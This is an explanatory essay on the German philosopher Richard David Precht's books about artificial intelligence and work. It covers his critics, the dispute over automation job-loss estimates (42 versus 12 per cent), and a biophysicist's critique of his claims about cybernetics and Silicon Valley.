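# Richard David Precht's books on artificial intelligence and their critics in Germany

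## Who Precht is, what he has written on AI, and why he is called a pop philosopher

Richard David Precht, born in Solingen in 1964, is a German philosopher, author and broadcaster, and one of very few people whose philosophy books can top the German bestseller lists. Since 2018 he has written four books on how digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work, culture and people's picture of themselves. Reviewers, scientists and other philosophers have disputed these books. Much of the dispute is about AI, and the rest is about Precht himself and whether someone who writes for a general audience on nearly everything has studied enough to judge a technical field.

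He earned a doctorate in German studies at Cologne in 1994 with a thesis on Robert Musil's novel *The Man Without Qualities*. He spent five years as a research assistant on a cognitive psychology project and won a prize for biomedical journalism in 2000, according to the Frankfurt Book Fair's profile *Richard David Precht*. Until his early forties he was mainly an arts journalist who also wrote novels. In September 2007, Goldmann published his introduction to philosophy, *Wer bin ich – und wenn ja, wie viele?* ("Who Am I – And If So, How Many?"). Precht arranged its 34 chapters under Immanuel Kant's three questions (what can I know, what ought I to do, what may I hope) and added findings from brain research and psychology. After the critic Elke Heidenreich recommended it, the book reached number one on the weekly *Der Spiegel*'s bestseller list, and it held that place for 16 weeks in 2008.

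In September 2012 ZDF, one of Germany's two national public broadcasters, gave Precht a late Sunday programme called *Precht*. The format was 45 minutes with one guest in a dark studio with no audience, six times a year according to its producer, Interscience Film. He also has a weekly podcast, *Lanz + Precht*, with the talk-show host Markus Lanz. Audible's listing shows that it had reached episode 243, about how AI wages war, by the end of April 2026. Leuphana University in Lüneburg and the Hanns Eisler music academy in Berlin both made him an honorary professor, a German title for outside teachers who do not hold a regular chair. He held the Leuphana title from 2011 until October 2023.

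### The four books

- *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker* ("Hunters, Herdsmen, Critics", 2018): machines will take over much of today's paid work, and society should use the chance to free people from wage labour, with a basic income to live on. The title plays on Karl Marx's picture of a future in which one person can hunt, rear cattle and write criticism on the same day without making a profession of any of it.
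- *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life", 2020): the technology industry works with a false image of the human, because what counts most in a life is a subjective sense of meaning, and the law should forbid "ethical programming", the building of moral decisions into machines.
- *Freiheit für alle* ("Freedom for All", 2022): the society that organised itself around paid employment is ending, and an unconditional basic income should let people choose their work for the meaning they find in it.
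- *Auserzählt?* (roughly "No Stories Left?", October 2026): AI is taking over storytelling and understanding as well as work, and so does away with the culture through which people used to develop themselves. This one is short, an essay of 144 pages.

In the oldest of these, from 2018, Precht envisioned machines doing the drudgery and leaving people time to think and criticise, but in the newest, from 2026, he fears that they will do the thinking too.

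### Reach, and how little it shows about influence

None of his other books has sold nearly as well as the 2007 book, which stayed on the *Spiegel* bestseller list from February 2008 to October 2012. Jeffries put its worldwide sales at more than a million copies, in 32 languages, in *German Philosophy Has Finally Gone Viral. Will That Be Its Undoing?*, a 2017 essay for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. (His literary agency's profile, *Richard David Precht*, lists 40 languages, but for three books combined.) Sales figures for the AI books are less detailed. Kirschfeld (2020) conceded at the start of a hostile review, *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, that the 2020 book had been on the *Spiegel* list "for weeks" by that December.

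Jeffries puts the television programme's audience at nearly one million, which is a lot for philosophy close to midnight. The podcast *Lanz + Precht* ranked first among German news podcasts on Spotify in August 2026, according to Podstatus' *Top News Podcasts in Germany*, though the ranking doesn't show how many people listen.

Arens, the ZDF editor responsible for Precht's programme, argued in *Gespräche, die nach Erkenntnis streben*, a tribute to ten years of the programme, that regular television had helped to make Precht's name familiar to every intellectually and politically interested person in Germany. His praise for his own broadcaster's choice is weak evidence, but he is probably close to right. When Precht told an audience in Passau one evening in November 2026 that AI threatens children's curiosity, the Austrian press agency APA had a story out the next morning, which News.at published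 as *Philosoph Precht* (2026).

All of this shows how much attention Precht gets, but there is very little evidence on whether he has changed what Germans think about AI or what any government does about it. Kirschfeld wrote that Precht "undoubtedly" influences public opinion, but his only evidence was the bestseller list. Sales don't prove influence, because people also buy books they already agree with or never finish. Showing influence would require something like a survey of readers before and after they read him, or a minister who adopted a measure he proposed.

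In 2011 Precht started a public debate by calling for a compulsory year of community service for school-leavers and for people entering retirement. In *Peter Sloterdijk und Richard David Precht*, a journal article on the two men as "media intellectuals", Osmanović (2017) reports that several talk shows and the tabloid *Bild* took up the idea and that politicians objected, but reports no change of policy.

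Precht's role in making philosophy popular in Germany is open to dispute. Jedicke (2015) writes in *Popular answers to life's big questions*, a Deutsche Welle report, that Precht's greatest achievement is "perhaps" to have created broad public interest in the subject. Markus Gabriel, a professor of philosophy at Bonn, told Jedicke that the universities deserved more of the credit because they had trained more philosophers than ever before.

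### What the reproach consists of

"Pop philosophy" is philosophy for a mass audience, and the term is seldom a compliment in the feuilleton, the arts and ideas pages of German newspapers, where much of the country's intellectual debate takes place. Kirschfeld attributes the description of Precht as the "Popstar" among German philosophers to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Sichrovsky (2026), in *Richard David Precht über KI*, still introduced him as a man whom some call a pop star of philosophy and others an inspiring thinker. Jeffries came across the description "the Mick Jagger of the non-fiction book". The pop label combines at least four separate complaints, which do not all have to be true of the same person.

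The oldest criticism of Precht is that he simplifies. Gustav Falke, reviewing the 2007 bestseller for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* in March 2008, complained that there was nothing to learn from it, under a headline about how simple it all seems. The angriest version of the criticism came from Hüffer (2022), in *Du willst es doch auch*, after Precht and the philosopher Svenja Flaßpöhler discussed on television whether people had become too sensitive to argue. Hüffer called the conversation "Philosophie-Posing". He wrote that the two hardly disagreed and so unintentionally illustrated the problem they were discussing. Without objections, he argued, there are only theses and no philosophy. He added that the columnist Margarete Stokowski had found such performances humiliating for the whole discipline.

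But Hüffer mostly blamed the audience, which he said wants a message quickly and gets one. He also had a satirical novel about television philosophers to sell, and a note at the end of the piece gives its price. His point about missing disagreement is still a good one, but it concerns a television format. A book has room for objections, so each of Precht's has to be judged by whether he included them.

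Another complaint is that Precht is unoriginal. Gabriel told Jedicke that he is a "philosophy performer" who has no theory of his own and repeats what others have said, though he says it clearly. Reviewers had made the same complaint about his 2013 book on German schools, *Anna, die Schule und der liebe Gott*, before he wrote about AI. Peter Praschl wrote in *Die Welt* that the book's diagnosis was correct but nothing in it was original, and Jürgen Kaube wrote in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* that it offered old theses with few arguments to support them.

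Critics tend to confuse a lack of original theory with a lack of careful research. A popular author can do without original theory, just as a good history of physics doesn't need to contain new physics. Careful research means reading the existing studies, finding out who does what, and checking that claims are true. Kirschfeld's complaint is about research, because he thinks an author who turns out one bestseller after another cannot do it thoroughly. For a book on AI, that would be much more damaging than a lack of theory, and it can be tested by checking the book's claims one by one.

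Precht is also called a pop philosopher because he covers so many subjects. On its page for *Precht*, ZDF promises answers on everything "from the concept of freedom to the financial crisis", and his books cover love, ethics, animals, schools and the labour market. Some journalists would not call him a philosopher at all. The morning after the first broadcast, Bernhardt (2012), in *Prechts TV-Premiere (I)*, agreed with a friend who was indignant that fellow journalists could call Precht a philosopher and get away with it. His headline quoted the first half of a Latin saying that means "had you kept silent, you would have remained a philosopher".

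Osmanović makes the point about credentials in the terms of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. The classical intellectual earns prestige through scholarly or artistic work and then uses it in public debate, whereas Precht gained fame first and academic honours later. His bestseller came in 2007 and his Lüneburg professorship in 2011, which fits this account, although his doctorate and research job came well before either. Osmanović does not object to Precht's breadth, since Jean-Paul Sartre also held that a writer should take part in every conflict of his time and is not thought less of for it.

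Precht's celebrity is the last reason he is called a pop philosopher, and the one where his critics are weakest. From 2002 to 2012 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk and the writer Rüdiger Safranski hosted ZDF's previous philosophy programme, *Das Philosophische Quartett*. According to Jeffries, the broadcaster was worried about ratings and replaced them with Precht. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it called it almost an irony of history that two hosts who had avoided the usual talk-show guests should make way for him of all people. Sloterdijk told the German press that Precht drew the same kind of public as André Rieu, a violinist popular above all with women past fifty, and he described their mood as "late-idealistic". Jeffries thought this read like sour grapes, and it concerns Precht's audience rather than whether his books are right.

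Precht does fit the label. In May 2017 he appeared on the celebrity edition of the German *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, where he played for charity and stopped at 64,000 euros. The Cologne tabloid *Express* filed *Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial*, its July 2026 piece on his fears about AI, under celebrities and showbusiness. Osmanović answers this criticism by saying that self-display is part of the job. Émile Zola staged himself as a public prosecutor when he defended Alfred Dreyfus, the Jewish officer whom a French court had wrongly convicted of treason, and people remember the defence because of the staging. That seems right, though Zola also had to be right about Dreyfus.

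### The case for popularising

Precht has never apologised for any of this. In a 2011 interview, which Osmanović quotes, he said that the post of "public philosopher" had been vacant in Germany. France, England, the Netherlands and Switzerland each had five or six Prechts, he said, while Germany had long had only Sloterdijk, because academic philosophy had withdrawn from the public. His dissatisfaction with academic philosophy goes back to his student days in Cologne around 1990, when, according to Jeffries, he found his professors' philosophy "ineffectual" and the professors boring middle-aged men in brown or navy suits. He wanted philosophers who led exciting lives and had something to say to other people.

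The claim that Germany lacked a public philosopher is exaggerated. Jürgen Habermas, the most eminent German philosopher of the period, fought a long and famous dispute over the Nazi past in the newspapers during the 1980s, and Jeffries credits him with showing Precht's generation how to use the press. But Habermas spoke up rarely and on chosen subjects, and his books are difficult, so he left room for Precht to explain Kant to a million buyers.

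Georg Reuchlein, Precht's publisher at the time of the 2007 book, made a similar case to Jedicke, saying that Precht had made philosophy accessible again, connected it to neuroscience and anthropology, and tied it back to daily life. Reuchlein had a commercial interest in thinking so, but reviewers without one said much the same. *Hard Times for the Ego* (2012), an article on the German portal deutschland.de, praised Precht as a travel guide who gets his readers past Kant and Wittgenstein with ease. Gabriel, who says Precht has no theory, agrees that he is clear.

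The underlying disagreement is about what philosophy is for. Interscience Film describes Precht's aim as returning philosophy to its proper function of understanding people's everyday problems and looking for solutions. Gabriel thinks this is a mistake. He told Jedicke that Germans expect philosophy to give them orientation for their lives, but that it cannot do so and instead teaches people to think "more cleanly and clearly". On his view, a popular philosopher who offers guidance on AI and the meaning of life is offering something philosophy can't provide, while Precht's view implies that professors have been neglecting their duty. The quality of a given book about AI doesn't depend on which view is right, since its advice can rest on sound facts or bad ones.

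In the preface to *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, Precht presents the book as a philosopher's essay on what AI does to our image of the human, and warns that he will not explain how the technology works or list its uses. Critics therefore can't fairly fault him for leaving out the engineering, but they can still challenge his factual claims about what AI researchers believe, why companies pay them, and how many jobs machines will take.

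## The books on work, and the dispute over how many jobs machines will take

Precht (2018), in *Jäger, Hirten, Kritiker*, separates work from wage labour. He holds that it is human nature to make things and realise oneself, but not to sit in an office from nine to five for pay. If machines end the wage-earning society, people may therefore lose very little and gain more control over their lives, provided that politicians rebuild the social system in time. He thinks politicians are instead making minor changes that won't prevent disaster. He subtitled the book "a utopia for the digital society", so he mainly has to make that society attractive and doesn't have to prove that the jobs will go.

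Precht (2022), *Freiheit für alle*, is a 544-page book based on what he describes as ten years of study at congresses, in companies and in the economic literature. He begins with computers that learn from data, which take over routine work quickly in banks, insurers and administration and more slowly in factories. A program can check the receipts that an insurance assessor checks now. Most of a tax adviser's work is similar for every client, and young lawyers in big firms spend their time searching emails and contracts. Customers do some of the remaining work themselves, for example by booking their own flights. Precht expects the new working world to need far fewer employees.

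Precht argues that a society that distributes income and status through jobs loses its basis as machines replace workers. In his view, Western industrial countries have produced enough for everybody since the 1960s and only have to settle how to distribute it, yet they still expect everyone who can work to work long hours. Governments that promote automation while trying to save every job are pursuing conflicting goals. People have also come to want more from work than pay. Even Germans with a job spend only about a tenth of their lifetime working. Precht calls the emerging society a *Sinngesellschaft*, a society organised around meaning. An unconditional basic income, which the state would pay to everyone without a means test or a duty to work, is meant to let people choose what they do.

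Precht's claim about meaning doesn't follow from his claim about machines. One of his examples is the hundreds of thousands of lorry drivers and waiters in Western Europe who looked for other work after the pandemic. People mostly do that when they expect to find another job, so the example is decent evidence that values are changing, but if anything it is evidence against a shortage of work.

A basic income can also be defended without the forecast of large job losses. The economist Thomas Straubhaar defends one as simple and fair, and would have it replace tax allowances and all social transfers. Precht, like much of the German debate, ties basic income to the end of wage labour, so the case for it depends heavily on the forecast. In *Die „Zukunft der Arbeit“*, a paper for FRIBIS, a basic-income research institute in Freiburg, Hartmann (2022) noticed the same framing in Markus Lanz's television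 programme of 14 April 2022 and in an episode of *Lanz + Precht* three weeks later. He thinks this is because no country has introduced a basic income yet, so people can only picture it in some future society.

Hüffer complained that nobody raises objections to Precht on television, but Precht discusses several in this book. He gives a chapter each to the worries that other people would turn lazy, that millionaires would get the money too, and that nobody could pay for it. Another chapter is titled "Why pilot schemes are not much use". There is good reason to distrust pilots, because someone whose payments stop after three years will probably keep their job. But without evidence from pilots, his case depends even more on his predictions about jobs.

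### How 42 per cent became 12

*The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), estimated that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk from computers. This is the most famous number in the dispute, and Precht thinks the paper is probably the best-known work on the future of employment ever written.

Frey and Osborne took descriptions of 702 occupations from a US Department of Labor database. With the help of robotics experts at a workshop, they marked 70 of these occupations 1 if a computer could do the work and 0 if it could not. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the marks depended on nine characteristics, which stood for three kinds of task that machines were bad at: handling objects in disorderly surroundings, being creative, and dealing with people. They used this pattern to calculate a score between 0 and 100 per cent for every other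 occupation. Workers in occupations that scored above 70 per cent counted as being at high risk.

Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015), in *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, explained that such a score is the probability that the experts would have called the occupation automatable. So a score of 90 for bookkeepers doesn't mean that nine in ten will lose their jobs.

The three economists wrote their report at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, for the German labour ministry. They first applied the American scores to German occupations. Where one German occupation matched several American ones, they spread its workers evenly across them. By this count, 42 per cent of German employees were in high-risk occupations.

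Bonin and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. They used an OECD survey that had asked people in Germany and the United States about their tasks at work. They estimated from the American answers how the scores depended on tasks, and then calculated a score for each surveyed German's job. By this method, only 12 per cent of German jobs and 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

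In an invented example, five bookkeepers each score 90 per cent and five social workers each score 10. Scored by occupation, half of the ten are at high risk, meaning above 70 per cent. But the bookkeepers also negotiate with clients, and the social workers also fill in forms. If taking these tasks into account lowers the bookkeepers to 65 and raises the social workers to 35, the average is still 50 per cent, but the share at high risk falls from half to zero. Something similar happened at ZEW, where the task-based scores clustered in the middle. Much of the fall from 42 to 12 per cent therefore comes from where Frey and Osborne set the threshold for high risk, and it doesn't mean that machines can do less than a third of what the two researchers thought.

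The 12 per cent figure is also uncertain. Bonin and colleagues found no clear relation in the survey between people's tasks and the scores of their occupations. They took this as a central result, concluding that people in supposedly high-risk occupations do some of the same tasks as people in safe ones. That may be right, but a statistical model with weak predictors gives almost everybody a middling score, whatever their real risk. Some of the drop could come from a survey too coarse to tell the jobs apart.

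Both figures also depend on what the experts thought possible in 2013. Frey and Osborne didn't expect machines to replace very creative occupations for decades, and their examples of creative products included rhymes, music and scientific theorems. AI systems now produce all of these, so anyone repeating the exercise today would have to reassess the 70 occupations.

Precht handles the numbers less carefully than he should. ING-DiBa's 2015 study *Die Roboter kommen* also applied the American scores to Germany and found 59 per cent of jobs, or 18.3 million of 30.9 million, under threat "in their present form". Precht repeats the explanation that the figure is high because Germany is more industrialised than the United States. But Bonin and colleagues, using the same scores and the same occupation-based approach, got a lower share for Germany than the 49 per cent they calculated for the United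 States, so industry can hardly explain the 59 per cent. A more likely reason is that the two teams matched occupations differently and counted different workers.

He also wrongly credits Frey and Osborne with calculating how fast each technology would spread, what it would cost, and how that compared with wages. Bonin and colleagues describe the study's method step by step, and no such calculation appears in it. They criticise the study for leaving out the legal and social obstacles to new technology and the jobs that automation creates. Precht's mistake makes an estimate of what is technically possible look like a forecast of what companies will do.

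### Can anyone calculate the upheaval?

Precht answers the economists in a chapter whose subtitle means roughly "economists turn the past into the future". Most leading German economists, he writes, are conservative or liberal and take comfort from history. In 1978 *Der Spiegel* announced on its cover that progress causes unemployment, but by the mid-1980s unemployment was falling. Typesetters became media designers, and cash machines did not put masses of bank staff out of work. He compares the economists' attitude to a Cologne saying that things have always turned out all right so far.

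Some economists do reason this way. The head of IZA, a labour research institute in Bonn, argued in a press release that new jobs had always balanced those that disappeared so far (IZA, 2017). Precht is right that this record doesn't guarantee the same result next time.

His reply doesn't refute the ZEW report, however, because Bonin and colleagues give reasons why jobs might survive, and the politics of German economists have no bearing on whether those reasons are right. When a machine takes over an employee's routine tasks, the employee can spend that time on other tasks. Firms that automate may become more productive and earn more, which creates jobs, and somebody has to build the machines. Bonin and colleagues concluded only that total employment was not *necessarily* in danger, and they admitted that researchers understood these connections incompletely. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2020)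 went further and wrote that no end of work was in sight.

Precht reports two of the economists' criticisms fairly and at length: technical experts exaggerate, and a job that a machine could do is not yet a lost job. He also says that the Oxford study is about the potential for automation, not actual unemployment. Yet on the next page he writes that all the industrial countries would be in chaos if only half of these predictions came true, although the Oxford researchers had not predicted unemployment.

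Precht called the next chapter "Critique of Empirical Reason", after Kant, and asks in its subtitle whether anyone can calculate the upheaval. If nobody can, his own side can't rely on its percentages either. Yet he claims at the start of this part of the book that things are "very likely" different this time, which needs some support.

Precht's best argument is that earlier automation took over simple routines, whereas learning systems vary their own behaviour and move on to more demanding tasks, so workers have fewer kinds of work to move into. Frey and Osborne argue similarly that education used to keep people ahead of machines, but machines are now catching up. This is a serious reason to expect displacement, though it doesn't show how many new jobs will appear.

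Precht also argues from history. He writes that the steam engine helped to end the rule of nobility and church, and that hardly a monarch saw it coming. He too is projecting the past onto the future, but he uses political upheavals where the economists use employment figures. Either approach is fair, but he can't then treat the method as a weakness particular to the economists.

Precht also cites the American economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found in 2017 that each multipurpose robot in the United States had replaced about 3.3 jobs on average. As he points out, this is better evidence than any of the percentages because it measures what machines have already done. In Germany, by contrast, the trade magazine New Business (2018) reported a later ZEW finding that machines had replaced five per cent of employees within five years, but that their increased use had raised the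 total number of jobs by one per cent. Böckler Impuls (2015), a trade-union research bulletin, gave a scenario in which German industry would lose 490,000 jobs by 2025 and gain 430,000. On these figures, many people have to change jobs, which can be miserable, but wage labour does not end.

Precht concedes most of this for the period up to 2021. He saw no mass unemployment in Germany, and few companies had saved as much on staff as they had hoped. His explanation is that people overestimate what a technology does in the short run and underestimate what it does in the long run. That may well be true here, but he sets no date by which the jobs must be gone, so it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. His uncertainty would support the more modest position that the state should plan for a collapse in paid work because nobody can rule one out, just as people insure houses that will probably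 never burn down. This justifies preparing a basic income, but it is a much weaker argument for introducing one now.

Precht's view of which jobs are exposed has proved more accurate. Bonin and colleagues calculated an average automation score of 80 per cent for Germans with no more than primary education and 18 per cent for those with a doctorate, and they expected machines to take over mainly low-skilled tasks. Precht was already writing about lawyers and tax advisers in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

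### The warning about computer science

In November 2026 Precht claimed that another of his predictions had come true. He told Sichrovsky that ten years earlier he had advised parents not to let a child study computer science unless the child was exceptionally brilliant. Run-of-the-mill computer scientists would die out, he said, "as we are just now seeing".

Precht named no book, lecture or interview from that time. Around 2019, at the age of 54, he told NZZ am Sonntag that schools built to prepare children for particular kinds of work were no longer any good, because they kept people from following their inclinations. This fits the advice but is much vaguer. *Freiheit für alle* fits it less well, because Precht wrote there that fully automated machines and software specialists would increasingly replace toolmakers, engineers, drivers and warehouse managers. Perhaps he meant only the luminaries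 among those specialists, but a parent who read that sentence in 2022 would more likely have encouraged a child to study computing.

Precht told Sichrovsky that the prediction had come true, citing as proof that Microsoft had just offered a quarter of its staff the chance to leave. But offering people the chance to leave is different from dismissing them, and Microsoft's staff also includes salespeople and lawyers. One American company also doesn't represent the German labour market. A proper test would follow German computing graduates over several years and compare average ones with the best, whom Precht exempted from the prediction. It would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy, in which companies hire fewer programmers anyway.

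## The 2020 book on AI and the meaning of life, and its scientific critic

Precht wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens* in early 2020, between his two books on work, and was still writing it when the coronavirus halted public life. In it he asks what happens to people's idea of themselves when they start comparing themselves with machines, whereas the books on work are about what machines will do to people's jobs.

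Precht opens with a 2019 literary festival in Cologne, where a panel discussed whether the Earth could still be saved. He answered that he saw two great movements. One tries to break out of endless growth and will sooner or later have to overcome capitalism. The other is transhumanism, which seeks to overcome the human being by using technology to escape our biological limits. He meant its boldest form, in which people give up their bodies and live on in another storage medium. He writes that the audience grew restless because people in Cologne like being human.

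He then tells the history of computing alongside that of environmentalism, starting with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and finds little contact between the two. He compares humanity to a madman who knows his cellar is on fire and keeps extending the attic. He cites researchers in Dresden who expected the World Wide Web to use as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world did in 2011, and physicists in Ontario who expected digital technology's greenhouse gas emissions to reach about half those of all transport by 2040. Forecasts that far ahead are unreliable, but he took up the subject early. In 2020 he could still complain that hardly anyone in the AI debate talked about energy, which is no longer true.

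### Humans as the "other" of AI

Precht argues that people in the West saw themselves as the opposite of nature for two and a half thousand years. Greek philosophers credited humans with *logos* (reason, judgement and language) and regarded plants and animals as trivial by comparison. Now machines calculate better than people do, and according to Precht they also see and hear better. He concludes that anyone who still thinks reason makes us human must see people as slow computers that need an upgrade through drugs, brain implants or a copy of the brain in software. Precht thinks Silicon Valley already sees people this way. He writes that its "high priests" teach us to see humans as incomplete machines, when we should see machines as incomplete humans.

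Precht avoids this conclusion by rejecting the premise that people are defective calculators. He describes them as sensitive, vulnerable beings who need a response from others and give their lives meaning by turning them into a story. He therefore calls humans the "other" of artificial intelligence and no longer of nature, which puts them much closer to animals than the Greeks did. For him, meaning is the background against which anything people do beyond bare survival makes sense. It is subjective and more than a sum of happy moments, so a device that supplies more such moments doesn't necessarily make anyone's life more meaningful.

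This is a good argument against measuring human worth by processing power. But anyone who defines human beings by what computers can't do has to revise the definition whenever computers improve. Precht could avoid this problem by relying on feeling alone, since a program can become much more capable without feeling anything, but he also relies on claims about abilities.

Precht also describes the industry's false image of humans in two ways that don't fit together. In the opening chapters, he accuses AI researchers of overrating logic and assuming that people think far more logically than they do. But in an interview with *Der Spiegel* in August 2020, which Kirschfeld quotes, he said that Silicon Valley sees the human being as a reflex mechanism, no different from a laboratory rat, which would mean that it credits people with too little logic rather than too much.

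Both descriptions may be true, but of different people. A company that sells advertising may treat its users like rats, while someone who hopes to upload his brain thinks of the mind as software. Precht would then need evidence for each description. The enthusiasts he names in the opening chapters include Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom, who made their careers in Massachusetts, Pittsburgh and Oxford. In those chapters he also cites Donald Knuth of Stanford, who did work in Silicon Valley, but in support of his own view. Knuth had said that AI could do nearly everything that requires thinking but hardly anything that people and animals do without thinking.

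### Claims about what machines cannot do

Despite the warning in his preface that he won't explain the technology, Precht makes several claims about machines within a few pages.

Precht writes that humans, unlike computers, do not think by rules. By 2020 this picture of computers poorly described the leading AI systems. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go master Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions from huge numbers of games, not from hand-written rules for good moves. Precht knows that programs can do this, because in the previous chapter he describes neural networks that learn from experience and generalise. He is more convincing when he adds that a fixed objective limits what a computer decides, since AlphaGo could only try to win.

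He adds that AlphaGo did not remotely understand what it was doing, couldn't explain it, and had no idea why people play games. That is fair to AlphaGo, which outputs only moves and so can't explain anything, but he uses it to support a claim about computers in general. Today's chatbots will explain a Go move, though their explanation may not match how they chose it.

Precht also borrows a definition from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described intelligence as what you use when you don't know what to do. By that definition, a program that proves a theorem nobody knew how to prove is intelligent, and AI systems now prove such theorems. Precht was right that visionaries since the 1960s had kept promising human-level intelligence within a decade and had been wrong every time. But his conclusion that better pattern recognition was still far from real intelligence looks much weaker now,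 and by October 2026 he was asking what remains of culture if AI works more creatively than people.

Precht could reply that intelligence without feeling isn't *real* intelligence. The paperback of his book, which reached its sixth printing in December 2025 with the preface unchanged, carries a blurb to the effect that AI has something to do with intelligence, hardly anything with understanding and nothing at all with reason. But if "real" intelligence requires feeling by definition, the claim no longer describes what machines can do, and no test could count against it. The charge of thin technical grounding is therefore justified for these passages. It doesn't affect his thesis about meaning, which could be true even if machines could do everything.

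### The proposed ban on ethical programming

The publisher advertises the book with Precht's demand for a ban on "ethical programming". A literary agency's English summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, gives one reason for the ban: morality reflects people's emotional connections to the world, so nobody can reduce it to a line of code. The publisher's blurb adds that AI cannot judge people without making society less humane.

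The first reason doesn't justify a ban, because if nobody can give a machine morality, there is nothing to forbid. A speed limiter in a lorry has no morality either, yet it enforces a rule that people made for moral reasons. The case for a ban has to rest on the danger that people will leave judgements about other people to machines. This worry is much older than Precht's book. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued since the 1970s that some decisions should never be left to computers, even if computers could make them. He had written Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. Pörksen interviewed him about AI's image of the human in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz*.

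Taken literally, Precht's ban would do harm. Lenders already use software to help decide who gets a loan, and a researcher who tries to make such software fair is building a moral standard into a machine. So is a company that trains a chatbot to refuse to help with a poisoning. If the law forbade this work, the software would go on making decisions with no moral standard at all. Precht may mean something narrower, that machines should not make such decisions about people in the first place. That position is defensible, but it would ban automated judgement rather than the building of moral standards into machines.

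### Cybernetics, behaviourism and the laboratory rat

The publisher also quotes the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, whose reviewer called the book a clever essay and hoped its readers would use their natural intelligence to see through the hype about AI. Publishers choose favourable quotes, so this shows little about the book's reception. Kirschfeld's review, which the political magazine *Cicero* published on 6 December 2020, is much more detailed. Kirschfeld is a biophysicist and a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, so he was defending his own discipline and, in Cyber Valley, his own region. He found the book exciting to read and thought Precht was right to warn about companies that collect personal data without detailed consent.

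Kirschfeld first objects to the laboratory rat. Precht had told *Der Spiegel* that Silicon Valley takes its image of the human from cybernetics, the study of control by feedback in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Kirschfeld explains feedback control with a ship. The compass shows the actual course, and if it differs from the intended one, motors move the rudder until the two agree. The eye works similarly. In bright light, the pupil narrows until the right amount of light reaches the retina.

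The example of the rat comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by stimulus, response and reward. An experimenter rewards a rat for pressing a lever, and the rat presses it more often. Here the experimenter controls the behaviour from outside, whereas a cybernetic system has a target and corrects its own deviations from it. Kirschfeld is right that a control loop is more complicated than a reflex, although doctors do call the pupil's response a reflex.

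Precht had been using this comparison for years. *Anti-Aufklärung?* (Paul 2018) criticised a December 2017 interview in which Precht told the magazine *Focus* that Silicon Valley took its image of the human from cybernetics, not the Enlightenment. Precht said that the Enlightenment asks people to sharpen their own judgement, while cybernetics changes their behaviour by changing their surroundings, as in animal experiments. In response, Paul cited Heinz von Foerster, a leading cyberneticist who in 1971 accused schools of training children to be predictable and whose ethical rule was to act so as to increase the number of choices. Paul argued that behaviourists can just about explain how a tennis player returns a ball, but not how a good player plans several shots ahead or how a jazz pianist improvises.

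The separation is less clear than Paul suggests. He reports that the historian of science Peter Galison counts Wiener and his co-authors among the behaviourists because of a paper they published in 1943, though Paul reads the paper as a criticism of behaviourism. Paul also shares much of Precht's complaint. He describes the big platforms as vacuum cleaners for data that also select what each person sees. But he thinks critics who blame cybernetics for this weaken their own case, because its original texts contain some of the best arguments they could use.

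Kirschfeld goes further than Paul. He admits that Wiener and others explained some human abilities as control processes, but says nobody ever thought this applied to all human behaviour. Karl Steinbuch, a well-known German cyberneticist, came very close to that idea. A physicist who became professor of communications engineering in Karlsruhe, he wrote the bestseller *Automat und Mensch* (1961) ("Automaton and Human Being") and subtitled its fourth edition "Towards a Cybernetic Anthropology". Aumann (2007), in *Kybernetik als technisch bedingte Wissenschaft und als wissensbasierte Technologie*, quotes what Steinbuch called the thesis of cybernetics: the arrangement and physical interaction of an organism's parts can in principle explain life and mental processes completely. Aumann writes that, on this view, a human being is nothing but a particularly complex information-processing machine.

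Kirschfeld could answer that Steinbuch was writing about physics and information in general, not just about control loops, which take up one of eighteen chapters in a later edition of his book. On that narrow reading, Kirschfeld's sentence may be true. But Precht was talking about cybernetics' image of the human, and Steinbuch had set one out under almost that name. In 1971 Steinbuch still saw no reason to expect work on machine intelligence to run into anything cybernetics couldn't explain.

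Precht's mixture of cybernetics and animal experiments has a German precedent in Steinbuch's work. Around 1960 Steinbuch designed an electrical circuit, the "learning matrix", to imitate the conditioned reflex that Ivan Pavlov had found in dogs. During a learning phase, the circuit received a set of signals together with their meaning and linked the two. Afterwards, the signals alone were enough to call up the meaning.

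Steinbuch is a counterexample to Kirschfeld's "nobody", but Precht still needs evidence for what people in Silicon Valley believe. According to Aumann, Steinbuch derived his anthropology from his engineering afterwards, and it did not guide cybernetic research. The computing pioneer Friedrich L. Bauer dismissed Steinbuch's learning matrix as humbug. When neural networks came back into fashion in the mid-1980s, the ideas reached Europe from the United States, and nobody referred to Steinbuch.

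### Profit, Cyber Valley and the last ten pages

Kirschfeld next disputes Precht's view of the role of money in AI research. He quotes Precht as writing that the goal of nearly all AI is more control and greater profit, and that by far the largest part of technical research in universities and industry comes from the search for new business models. In response, he cites the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has sites in Stuttgart and Tübingen and listed 735 papers for 2016 to 2018. Its researchers built a robot arm with artificial muscles that learned to play table tennis by trial and error. Others loaded a red blood cell with a cancer drug and iron particles and attached a bacterium to propel it, so that a magnetic field could steer it into a tumour cell.

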